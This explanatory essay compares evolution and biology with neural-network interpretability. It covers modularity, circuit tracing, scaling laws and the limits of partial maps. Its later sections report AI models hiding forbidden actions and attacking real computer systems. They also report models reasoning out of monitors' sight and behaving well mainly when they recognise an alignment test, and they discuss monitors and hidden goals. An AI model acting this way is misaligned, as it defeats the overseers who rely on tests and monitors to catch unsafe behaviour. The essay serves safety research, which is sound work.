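Some natural examples fit this account. Wentworth's post *Evolution of Modularity* (2019) repeats Alon's example of bacteria that swim towards food. Species need to follow different chemicals at different speeds, and they have separate components for sensing, processing and movement. By contrast, the ribosome, which builds proteins, has had almost the same job throughout the history of life, and most of its pieces have no obvious separate function. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (2007) tested the idea across species and found that bacteria from more changeable environments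 tended to have more modular metabolic networks.

But it is unclear how many natural environments change this way, with the same subproblems in new combinations, or whether they change often enough. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (2010) proposes a cause of modularity that doesn't depend on goals changing. One genome has to produce different patterns of gene activity in different parts of a body, and separate modules let evolution add a new pattern without disrupting the old ones.

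### A price on connections

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested a simpler cause. Connections in a body use material and energy and take up space. Clune and colleagues evolved small networks to detect, from eight pixels, whether there was an object on both the left and the right. In half of the 100 runs, selection favoured only correct answers. In the other half, it also favoured networks with short connections, but only a quarter of the time.

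After 25,000 generations, the runs with a connection cost had a median modularity score of 0.42, compared with 0.18 for the others. The score measures how many more links fall inside modules than chance would produce. The left and right inputs ended up in separate modules in 56% of the runs with a connection cost and in none of the others. The modular networks were also more accurate. When the task changed to finding an object on either side, they adapted in a median of three generations, compared with 65 for the others.

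Clune and colleagues mapped the possible networks and found that networks at every level of modularity could perform perfectly. Selecting only for correct answers therefore doesn't favor modular networks. Adding a penalty for connections favors them, because the perfect networks with the lowest penalty are modular.

### Do trained networks develop modules?

An ordinary neural network has no such pressure to use few or short connections. The computer multiplies by every weight in a layer, including those close to zero, and a long connection takes no more computation than a short one. Developers often use weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, but the same penalty favoured the mixed solution in the 2009 model, because two weights of ½ have a smaller sum of squares than a single weight of 1.

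Unlike weight decay, a penalty on the absolute size of the weights is the same for both solutions, and a penalty on the square root of the size is lower for the single weight. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (Shi, Ouyang and Qian, 2026) compared all three penalties on small networks that learned five arithmetic rules at once. Both alternatives to weight decay produced compact groups of weights that could still carry out one rule when the researchers silenced the other weights. Weight decay left larger groups that performed less well on their own. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) describes a similar result for networks that learned to navigate. As the penalty on connections increased, separate modules appeared for the two directions of movement, but performance collapsed when the penalty became too high.

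Noise can also make a network modular. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained networks on four unrelated functions, each with its own input and output. Ordinary training mixed the inputs in the early layers and separated them again later, although four separate channels would have been the obvious solution. Adding the same amount of noise to every neuron did not help, and Qian and colleagues show that in a simple network this is mathematically equivalent to weight decay. When the noise grew with a neuron's activity, as it does in real nerve cells, the four channels appeared. Strong noise also made the networks less accurate, and the number of training examples needed grew exponentially with the number of separate functions.

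These experiments used tiny networks, and the results from large language models are more mixed. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. They chose 46 tasks from four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. For each task they estimated which 0.1% of neurons mattered most. Two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, and two from different domains shared 3.0%. Disrupting the neurons for one task reduced accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain, but by only 2.5% on tasks in other domains.

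So networks can develop a useful division of labour without any penalty on activity or connections. The division is far from complete, since even tasks from different domains overlap about 60 times more than two random sets of this size, which would share only about 0.05% of their neurons. The result also covers only the most important neurons for each task, and the model's other neurons could still have mixed roles. Knowing which neurons matter for arithmetic shows a researcher where to look, but the researcher still has to work out how the model adds.

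### Modules that no single neuron reveals

Whether a network is modular can also depend on how researchers divide it. Suppose two neurons have activations *h*₁ and *h*₂, and the network uses *h*₁ + *h*₂ for grammar and *h*₁ − *h*₂ for meaning. Removing either neuron damages both abilities. But setting the sum to zero while leaving the difference unchanged damages only grammar, and setting the difference to zero while leaving the sum unchanged damages only meaning. The network therefore has two separate modules, each defined by a combination of the two activations rather than by a set of neurons.

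Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for hidden modules of this kind. They used double dissociation, a strict test from neuroscience in which removing one part harms only one task and removing another part harms only a second task. In one network trained on several cognitive tasks, no division of the neurons passed, and the score for separating two of the tasks was 0.00. When they allowed combinations of neurons, the score rose to 0.47. They also separated content from style in image models and grammar from meaning in language models, but there they relied largely on whether similar inputs ended up close together in each part, which is weaker evidence than removal.

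This makes trained networks look more orderly than they do in a search through their neurons. But Saha and colleagues had to name the two functions before they could look for the division between them, and someone studying an unfamiliar model may not know which functions to name.

### Evolution and gradient descent, step by step

Evolution and training both work through many small changes, but they differ in several ways that could affect how readable the result is.

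Mutations are not directed toward improvement, and selection acts on the whole organism. Suppose a random change to a part is equally likely to help or harm each function the part affects, independently of the others. Half of all changes are improvements if the part affects one function, but only about one in 1,000 improves every function if it affects ten. Evolution can therefore improve parts with few functions faster. Gradient descent calculates a direction for every weight at once, so it can adjust one weight to offset the side effects of changing another. Parts with many functions are less of an obstacle to it, so training favors parts with few functions less strongly than evolution does. In this respect, evolution seems more likely to produce structure that people can understand.

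An organism's ancestors also all had to survive long enough to reproduce. Evolution therefore added new machinery to the old while the animal kept working, and only history explains some of the result. A network does not have to perform well partway through training, so it can in principle reorganise more freely, though gradient descent also moves in small steps and may leave remnants of earlier solutions. The need to keep working helps biologists in one way, because it preserved important genes across very different species. That is how work on a fly's wings helped to explain a gene in mouse tumours.

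Physical noise makes organisms easier to understand than trained networks, because cells need designs that work with varying numbers of molecules, and this rules out many alternatives. A trained network runs on nearly exact arithmetic, so it can depend on delicate cancellations between large numbers of weights that would fail in a cell. Some developers add noise during training, but usually to improve performance, and Qian and colleagues found that the kind of noise matters.

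Inheritance probably also makes organisms easier to understand than neural networks. An animal grows from a genome far too small to list the connections in its brain, so development must reuse the same instructions many times. A neural network's file can store a separate number for every connection, so although training can produce repeated patterns, the network doesn't need to have a short description.

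Training on human text helps make language models understandable. A good way to predict what people write is to keep track of the things they write about, which may be why researchers find features they can name at once, such as those for French or legal language. Evolution had no such source of human concepts, and biologists had to invent ideas such as the enhancer. The advantage may shrink as models learn more from the results of their own attempts at a task, since they could then find useful concepts that no person has written down.

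These differences don't settle whether evolution or training produces more understandable systems. Evolution favors separate, sturdy parts for more reasons than training does, so the success of Alon's approach in bacteria is only modest evidence that it will work on networks. But developers can change the conditions under which a network forms, which biologists can't do for humans. If penalizing connections makes networks easier to understand, developers can add that penalty. So far this has taken a lot of extra compute, as with weight-sparse transformers.

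### The designed part of a network

Neural networks are also partly designed. People choose the objective and the architecture, so researchers can be sure of some facts about a network before they run any experiments. In a standard language model, for example, information can pass from one word to another only through the attention layers. If the model's answer depends on a name earlier in the text, that information must have travelled through attention. Some developers also build in separate groups of neurons, called experts, and a routing step that chooses which ones to use for each word, though this doesn't guarantee that each expert has a function a person would recognise.

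Other design choices make neural networks harder to study with biologists' tools. Olah warns that the standard ways of finding motifs need a network with few links. *E. coli*'s map contains only about 0.3% of the possible links, but in a typical neural network layer, every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. Every pattern the layout allows therefore appears everywhere, and none is more common than chance. A researcher could ignore weights below some size, but the motifs found would then depend on the cut-off.

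Most networks also pass information in one direction, which rules out loops within a single pass. Olah got around this for one circuit in an image network by treating its layers as moments in time. The circuit has neurons for dog heads facing left and neurons for dog heads facing right, and each group suppresses the other over several layers. Viewed this way, it has the same pattern as two genes that repress each other. Researchers found the circuit by studying particular neurons closely rather than by counting patterns across the whole network.

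### The same solution twice

Olah compares convergent evolution, such as echolocation in bats and dolphins, with features that recur across trained networks. Every image network Olah had studied by 2021 contained high-low frequency detectors, neurons that respond to a boundary between fine detail and a smooth area, such as the edge of an object against a blurred background.

Convergence would help with reverse engineering, because what researchers learned about one model would still apply to its replacement. But networks can converge in several senses. Two networks that both recognise dogs share an ability, as bats and dolphins share echolocation. If they also use the same features, they resemble two species that evolved the same chemical. If they compute those features with the same circuit, Olah thinks the closest comparison is the same mutation arising twice. Researchers can reuse a circuit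 diagram only if the networks converge in this last, strictest sense.

Han and colleagues found that their six models divided the tasks in much the same way. They interpret the similarity between these models and human brains as a sign that modularity may be a general property of intelligent systems. The models show that specialisation can arise without the energy constraints that brains face. GPT-2, an older model that could not do the reasoning tasks, separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning, so the finer division seems to come with the ability to reason.

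The wider conclusion is less secure, because the examples are not independent. All six models are language models trained on large collections of human writing, which may be why they resemble one another. This may also explain their likeness to brains, since human brains produced the text. If people write about arithmetic and about other people's feelings in different places and in different words, a model could learn to separate the two from its data. Han and colleagues checked that similar wording did not account for all of the overlap, but they could not test a capable model that had learned from something other than people. This hardly matters to someone who only wants to study the next language model, which will probably learn from human text too.

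### Fossils and checkpoints

A system's history can help to explain its present form, and interpretability researchers have a clear advantage over biologists in studying that history. Fossils preserve bones and shells far more often than soft tissue, and they almost never preserve the working molecules of a cell, so biologists mostly infer the history of genes by comparing living species. During training, developers can save complete copies of a network, called checkpoints. Researchers can run these earlier versions of the network and remove parts from them.

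Shi and colleagues used five checkpoints to see when their networks became specialised. They scored how much each layer's weights mattered for one rule and not the others. With a fairly strong penalty on connections, the median score in the deepest of the three layers rose from 0.516 after 1,000 passes through the training data to 0.883 after 5,000. The first layer stayed much less specialised. From the finished networks alone, they could have seen that the layers differed, but not that the deepest one was still becoming more specialised late in training.

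Researchers could also use checkpoints to settle questions that biologists can often only argue about. Olah suspects, with low confidence, that many neurons start to detect similar things, then one does it best and the others take on different tasks. Researchers with enough checkpoints could test this by tracking the neurons through training. They can also repeat a small training run with different data or random starting weights. Biologists can do something similar with bacteria, by freezing samples from an evolving population and reviving them later, but not with the ancestors of mammals.

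The training record still has gaps. Checkpoints don't directly record a brief change that happens between them, and a leading model costs too much to retrain to see how a different run would have turned out. Its developers also seldom release the checkpoints or training data. Knowing when a circuit appeared may narrow down its cause, but researchers still have to work out what the circuit does.

### A simple rule with a complicated product

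Some researchers think it is better to study the process that builds a system than the finished system. Konrad Kording, who had helped to test neuroscience's methods on a microprocessor, made this case with Timothy Lillicrap in 2019. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights, which encode information about many types of object. The code is therefore much easier to understand than the trained network. Lillicrap and Kording conjecture that brains are similar, and that neuroscientists would do better to concentrate on the rules of development and learning.

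People wrote the learning rules for neural networks, and knowing them has helped explain the networks' general tendencies. The squared penalty in weight decay explains why training often spreads a job over many weights, and a shortage of neurons explains why features overlap. If neuroscientists found the brain's learning rules, they could probably explain many of its general properties too.

But the code is only 100 lines long partly because it leaves out the training images, which determine most of what the network learns. The same code produces one network from photographs of dogs and another from X-rays. Someone who understood every line would know how both networks were trained, but would still have to examine the inside of the X-ray network to find out what makes it report a tumour.

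## Using a partial map to predict, repair or monitor

Doctors treated diabetes with insulin for about 50 years before biologists found the receptor it acts on. In 1889 Joseph von Mering and Oskar Minkowski removed a dog's pancreas, and the dog developed diabetes. In 1922 a team in Toronto injected purified extract of animal pancreas into Leonard Thompson, a 14-year-old dying of the disease, and his blood sugar fell to nearly normal. The extract contained insulin, a hormone that makes muscle and fat cells take up sugar from the blood.

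The Toronto team knew very little about how cells work, but they knew that the lack of one substance was causing the damage and that they could supply it. They could also measure a patient's blood sugar and adjust the dose, which matters because too much insulin can kill. Few diseases have both a single cause that is so easy to correct and an effect that is so easy to measure.

### Most drug candidates fail

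A drug company usually starts with a weaker clue. Its researchers pick a protein that seems to contribute to a disease, find a molecule that blocks or activates it, and test the molecule in cells and animals. Then they try it in people. According to an analysis of trials from 2011 to 2020 by the trade group BIO, 52% of candidates got through phase I, which mainly tests safety. Of those, 28.9% got through phase II, usually the first real test of whether the drug helps patients. Then 57.8% got through the larger phase III trials, and regulators approved 90.6% of the rest. A candidate's overall chance was therefore

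0.52 × 0.289 × 0.578 × 0.906 ≈ 0.079

or about 8%. Companies abandon some drugs for commercial reasons, so biology isn't to blame for every failure. But the low success rate in phase II suggests that researchers often know what a drug does to its target without knowing what it will do to the disease.

Better evidence about what causes a disease improves a drug's chances. In 2024 Eric Minikel and colleagues found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetics linked their target to the disease. People born with an unusual version of a gene provide a natural experiment, in humans rather than mice, on the protein it encodes.

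### Simulating a whole cell

A good enough simulation would let biologists predict a drug's effects before anyone took it. So far they have built something like this only for very small bacteria. In 2012 Jonathan Karr and colleagues published a simulation of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, which has 525 genes. They divided the cell's activity into 28 processes, such as copying DNA and building proteins, and wrote separate equations for each. For every simulated second, the program ran each process on its own and then updated the cell's shared stock of molecules.

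The simulation suggested why the cell's life cycle varies less in length than its individual stages do. Cells that started copying their DNA late had more time to accumulate its building blocks, so they copied it faster.

Karr and colleagues also disabled genes in the simulation, and it correctly predicted 79% of the time whether the bacterium could live without a given gene. Earlier experiments had classed 382 of the 482 protein-coding genes as essential, which is also 79%, so guessing "essential" for all of them would have done about as well. But that approach would never have identified a gene the cell can live without.

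In 2013 members of the same group compared simulated and measured growth in strains with one disabled gene. They used the mismatches to predict which enzymes ran faster or slower than in the simulation, and laboratory measurements confirmed some of these predictions.

More recently, researchers at the University of Illinois and elsewhere simulated JCVI-syn3A, a version of the minimal cell with about 20 extra genes, in three dimensions through its entire cycle of about 100 minutes. The simulation matches the real cell's doubling time and number of ribosomes, and predicts how unevenly the cell divides its contents between its two daughters. But the team used microscope images of real cells to guide the simulated cell's growth, so some of its matches with the real cell are not predictions. And if nobody knows what a gene does, the simulation can include the energy and materials used to make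 its protein, but not the protein's effect.

### From Dallas to Austin

Interpretability researchers already have what these biologists are trying to build, because a copy of a network is a perfect simulation of it. But they lack a description of the network that is short enough to use. Lindsey and colleagues looked for such descriptions in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes their method in detail.

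The researchers first train a substitute for Claude's neurons. It has 30 million features, only a few of them active at a time, each trained to reproduce part of what the neurons contribute to later layers. For each prompt, the researchers add back whatever the features missed as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also copy the model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, without trying to explain them. With these corrections, the substitute gives the same output as Claude on that prompt only.

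One feature's direct influence on another is then its activation multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. A Dallas feature with an activation of 3 and a connection of strength 0.5 to a Texas feature adds 1.5 to the Texas feature's input. A program calculates all these influences and discards the ones that barely affect the answer. The researchers then group features with related meanings by hand. The resulting diagram, called an attribution graph, shows the main steps between the prompt and the answer.

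One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude correctly completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised a similar sentence, or it could have worked out the state first. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin".

A graph of the substitute is only a hypothesis about Claude, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Claude itself. They labelled and grouped the features before they saw any results. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Claude answered with the capital of a different state. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it answer with something that wasn't a capital. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found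 with a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

The last result is impressive because careless damage to a network could easily cause a wrong answer, but would be unlikely to cause that particular one. On its own, the result could also mean that California features promote the word "Sacramento" by association, whether or not Claude normally uses the state as a step. The experiment on Dallas makes this less likely, because it shows that the Texas features depend on the city in the prompt.

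Some of the other agreement between graph and model is weaker evidence, because the method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so certain effects before that layer must match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in Claude's answers.

The graph also contains a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so Dallas promotes Austin both directly and through Texas. Lindsey and colleagues identify this as a feed-forward loop, a wiring pattern that Uri Alon counted in *E. coli*. In the bacterium, the loop filters out brief signals because a protein builds up slowly. The loop in the network can't do this because nothing builds up over time in a single pass.

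### How often tracing works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and think that even there they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing. This is a worse record than readers might expect from the Dallas example. But they report that experienced researchers tracing a prompt can often see the main mechanism within ten minutes and the overall picture within an hour or two, though checking what they find takes longer.

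A traced part can also help explain a model's behaviour on very different prompts. In arithmetic problems, one feature responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which gives a number ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. The journal's first volume appeared around 1960, and the model was in effect adding 36 to 1959 to get 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as they expected.

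### Repairing one wrong answer

When a language model answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9, researchers at Transluce corrected the mistake by suppressing activations associated with dates and Bible verses. This work is closer to medicine, because the researchers were trying to fix something. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky recalls applauding hard because this was the first time he had seen anyone trace a language model's mistake to an internal influence and remove that influence.

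Yudkowsky also called it one foot of progress up a thousand-foot mountain. The researchers were no closer to explaining how language models hold a conversation, which no earlier AI could do.

Yudkowsky is right that the repair explained little, but insulin shows that a treatment doesn't need to explain much. The repair's likely side effects are a bigger problem. 11 September comes after 9 September, so a model with those activations permanently suppressed might get a question about those dates wrong. Developers would need to know when to apply the correction as well as where, and to test it on many other questions, much as drug companies test for side effects.

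### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from trying to explain models completely. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team used to aim mainly to break networks into understandable parts and describe how these interact. It now concentrates on work it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on studying models at other levels of abstraction.

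Part of the reason is that other ways of supervising models may be getting less reliable. Developers often read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. The team also has incidents to investigate, including cases where models attacked real computer systems or tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take. To explain such an incident, investigators need to know what drove the model's decisions, which its own account may leave out.

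Lindsey adds that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved hard, while tools that translate a model's activations into ordinary text have worked better. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

Even a fairly accurate monitor can be hard to use. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 90% of dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million conversations, it would catch 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. The monitor could still help a developer choose which conversations to examine more closely, but shutting the model down at every alarm would mostly interrupt harmless work.

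Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Its researchers now choose practical problems where they think they have an advantage, and judge progress by experiment. Disappointing results with sparse autoencoders had made complete maps look less promising. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a 2026 overview, notes that such maps also generally did no better than simpler methods at detecting lies.

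Some researchers still aim for a complete map. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, argued that researchers had misread much of the evidence for superposition. *I Can See Everything*, a review of the claim and the reactions to it, gives the example of a famous neuron in an image network that responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata's team treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "neuron poles". The team judged that about 90% of these poles had one main function, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata also expects each explained neuron to make its neighbours easier to explain, as in a crossword.

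If this is right, both teams may have changed course too early. But *I Can See Everything* warns against comparing the 90% with much lower earlier figures, because researchers measured those differently. It also reports that interpretability researchers were less excited than people outside the field. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron for feeling vindicated when a cheap purchase works better than an expensive one. If labels can be that specific, almost any collection of texts might seem to share something, so a label needs to predict the neuron's response to new texts. Even a good label describes only when a neuron is active, not how the rest of the network uses that activity.

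### Laws about averages

Some physicists hope to find simple laws for neural networks, and think a list of parts is the wrong thing to look for. A few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, predict most of what people want to know about a gas, so nobody explains it by following every molecule. As evidence that neural networks may have similar laws, these physicists point to signs that different networks follow similar paths during training and end up representing things in similar ways.

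Neural networks already have some laws of this kind. A scaling law predicts a model's average error from the amount of computation used in training, *C*. A common form is

error = *E* + *A*/*C*^α

Here *E* is the error that no amount of computation would remove, and *A* and α are numbers that researchers estimate from smaller models. If α is 0.05, ten times as much computation multiplies the removable part of the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. A developer can use the formula to predict a model's average error before training it, without understanding any of its neurons.

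*The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay on Cammarata's claim, makes a related comparison with steam engines. Engineers built working engines before anyone could explain them, and the attempt to explain them led to thermodynamics. This precedent is encouraging, but such laws leave out the condition of a particular machine. An engineer can use thermodynamics to calculate the limit on an engine's efficiency, but has to inspect the boiler to find out whether it will burst.

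Critics of the physics approach make the same objection about AI safety. One oddly worded sentence may be enough to get past a model's safeguards. If researchers average a risk measure over a million conversations, a single disastrous one changes the average by at most a millionth of the measure's range. A summary quantity is also of little use for safety unless developers can change it easily and predictably. One reply is that a general law can still help by ruling things out, as thermodynamics rules out perpetual motion. A law that ruled out deception would be valuable, but nobody has found one yet.

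### Predicting without explaining

Another option is to accept good predictions without an explanation. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape of a protein from its sequence, often about as accurately as a laboratory measurement. It does not give biologists a set of rules for how proteins fold, but for many purposes they need only the shape.

AlphaFold could learn to predict protein shapes because biologists had already measured well over 100,000 of them. They could also test it fairly by having it predict shapes that other laboratories had measured but not yet published. AlphaFold is less helpful for proteins that have no fixed shape, and a drug company can't tell from a correct shape alone whether blocking the protein will help patients.

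Researchers could similarly train one AI to predict when another will misbehave, and Anthropic's translation tools already use one model that people don't fully understand to interpret another. Such predictions should work best for common mistakes, which provide plenty of examples for training and testing. There may be hardly any examples of rare and serious misbehaviour, and there would be none of a kind that nobody has seen.

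### Showing that a behaviour is absent

A doctor can reasonably prescribe a drug that helps most patients, even if nobody can say in advance which ones. Developers can treat some faults in a model the same way, because halving its arithmetic mistakes is worthwhile. But an average improvement doesn't establish that a model will never help anyone build a biological weapon.

Medicine has this problem too, with rare side effects. If one patient in 10,000 gets a side effect, there is a 74% chance that nobody in a trial of 3,000 people will get it. Regulators can therefore rarely be sure that a drug is harmless before patients start taking it. They accept this risk because the drug's benefits can outweigh it and because they can withdraw the drug later.

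More testing does not remove the problem. If a million independent tests turn up no failure, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about three in a million. At that rate, a model could still fail about 3,000 times in a billion similar requests. This estimate holds only if the tests resemble real use, which is unlikely if someone is deliberately searching for a request that makes the model fail.

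Looking inside the model might give better evidence of absence, but only if the method would probably have found the problem. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and that an inspection finds such a goal 30% of the time when it exists and never reports one that doesn't. If the inspection finds nothing, the chance of a hidden goal falls only to

(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 7.2%

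If the inspection caught 99% of hidden goals, the chance would fall to about 0.1%. Lindsey and colleagues put their method much closer to the first case. They think that it could catch some problems by luck, but that finding nothing would justify only a "very modest update" towards believing a model is safe.

A partial map helps least when researchers want to show that a model lacks something, such as a circuit for deception. They would also have to account for the parts the map leaves unexplained, including the error nodes and the three-quarters of prompts on which tracing gave little insight. By contrast, one traced circuit can show that a model does something, as in the Dallas experiments, and a repair needs only one place to intervene.

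### A new model every few months

Human insulin is the same molecule it was in 1922, so what doctors have learned about it is still useful. Lindsey and colleagues published their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku five months after the model's release, and by the end of 2026 Anthropic's safety researchers had to worry about Claude Mythos 5.2 instead. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports Amodei's view that a six-week delay is substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

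Biologists also study some things that keep changing. Influenza changes so quickly that manufacturers update the vaccine every year, which they can do because the method of making it stays largely the same. Interpretability researchers are in a similar position if they can rerun a method on each new model. They would have to train a new set of features, but most of that work is automated. But the method might stop working if developers change how models reason.

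Developers also control the pace of change in their models, which nobody can do with influenza. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its security and safety work. According to Mathur, it also plans to check important new training techniques before adopting them, to see how they affect people's ability to monitor a model. These measures could keep existing tools useful for longer, though a company that takes them alone may fall behind its competitors.

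### Subjects that talk and recognise tests

Unlike a cell, a language model can describe what it is doing, but its description may be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and then to explain how it got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method taught in school. But in the traced circuit, one path estimated that the total was near 92, another used the final digits 6 and 9 to determine that it ended in 5, and the two results combined to give 95.

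Claude was probably not lying about how it did the addition. Training on human text had taught it how people explain addition, but it had learned separately how to get the answer. Doctors know that patients can be mistaken about why they feel ill, but they still ask because the answer often suggests what to test. A model's account of itself can be useful in the same way if researchers check it against the model's activations.

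The reasoning a model writes while it works is often more informative than an explanation it gives afterwards. Developers commonly have a second AI read this reasoning for signs of trouble, as *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains. The post is from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release. In the technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

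Models can also recognise a test. In AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Patients in a drug trial also know they are in one, which can change how they feel or what they report. Trial designers therefore give some patients a placebo, so that treated and untreated patients have the same expectations. Nobody has an equivalent for a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test, because its behaviour in the test has to be compared with its behaviour in real use.

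Models that reason about what an evaluator wants can look less safe in tests than they are in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reason this way respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised the researchers. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though they gave the wrong rate of misbehaviour. OpenAI also warns that the next generation of models may easily recognise a test environment as artificial even if it seems realistic to the current one.

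If a partial map includes the activity that goes with recognising a test, researchers can suppress that activity and run the test again. Drug trials have no counterpart to this. Anthropic tried it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and in some tests the model misbehaved more often. This showed that its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising the test, and the researchers could learn this without understanding the rest of the model. But they could suppress only the activity they had found, and the model may have had other ways of recognising the test.
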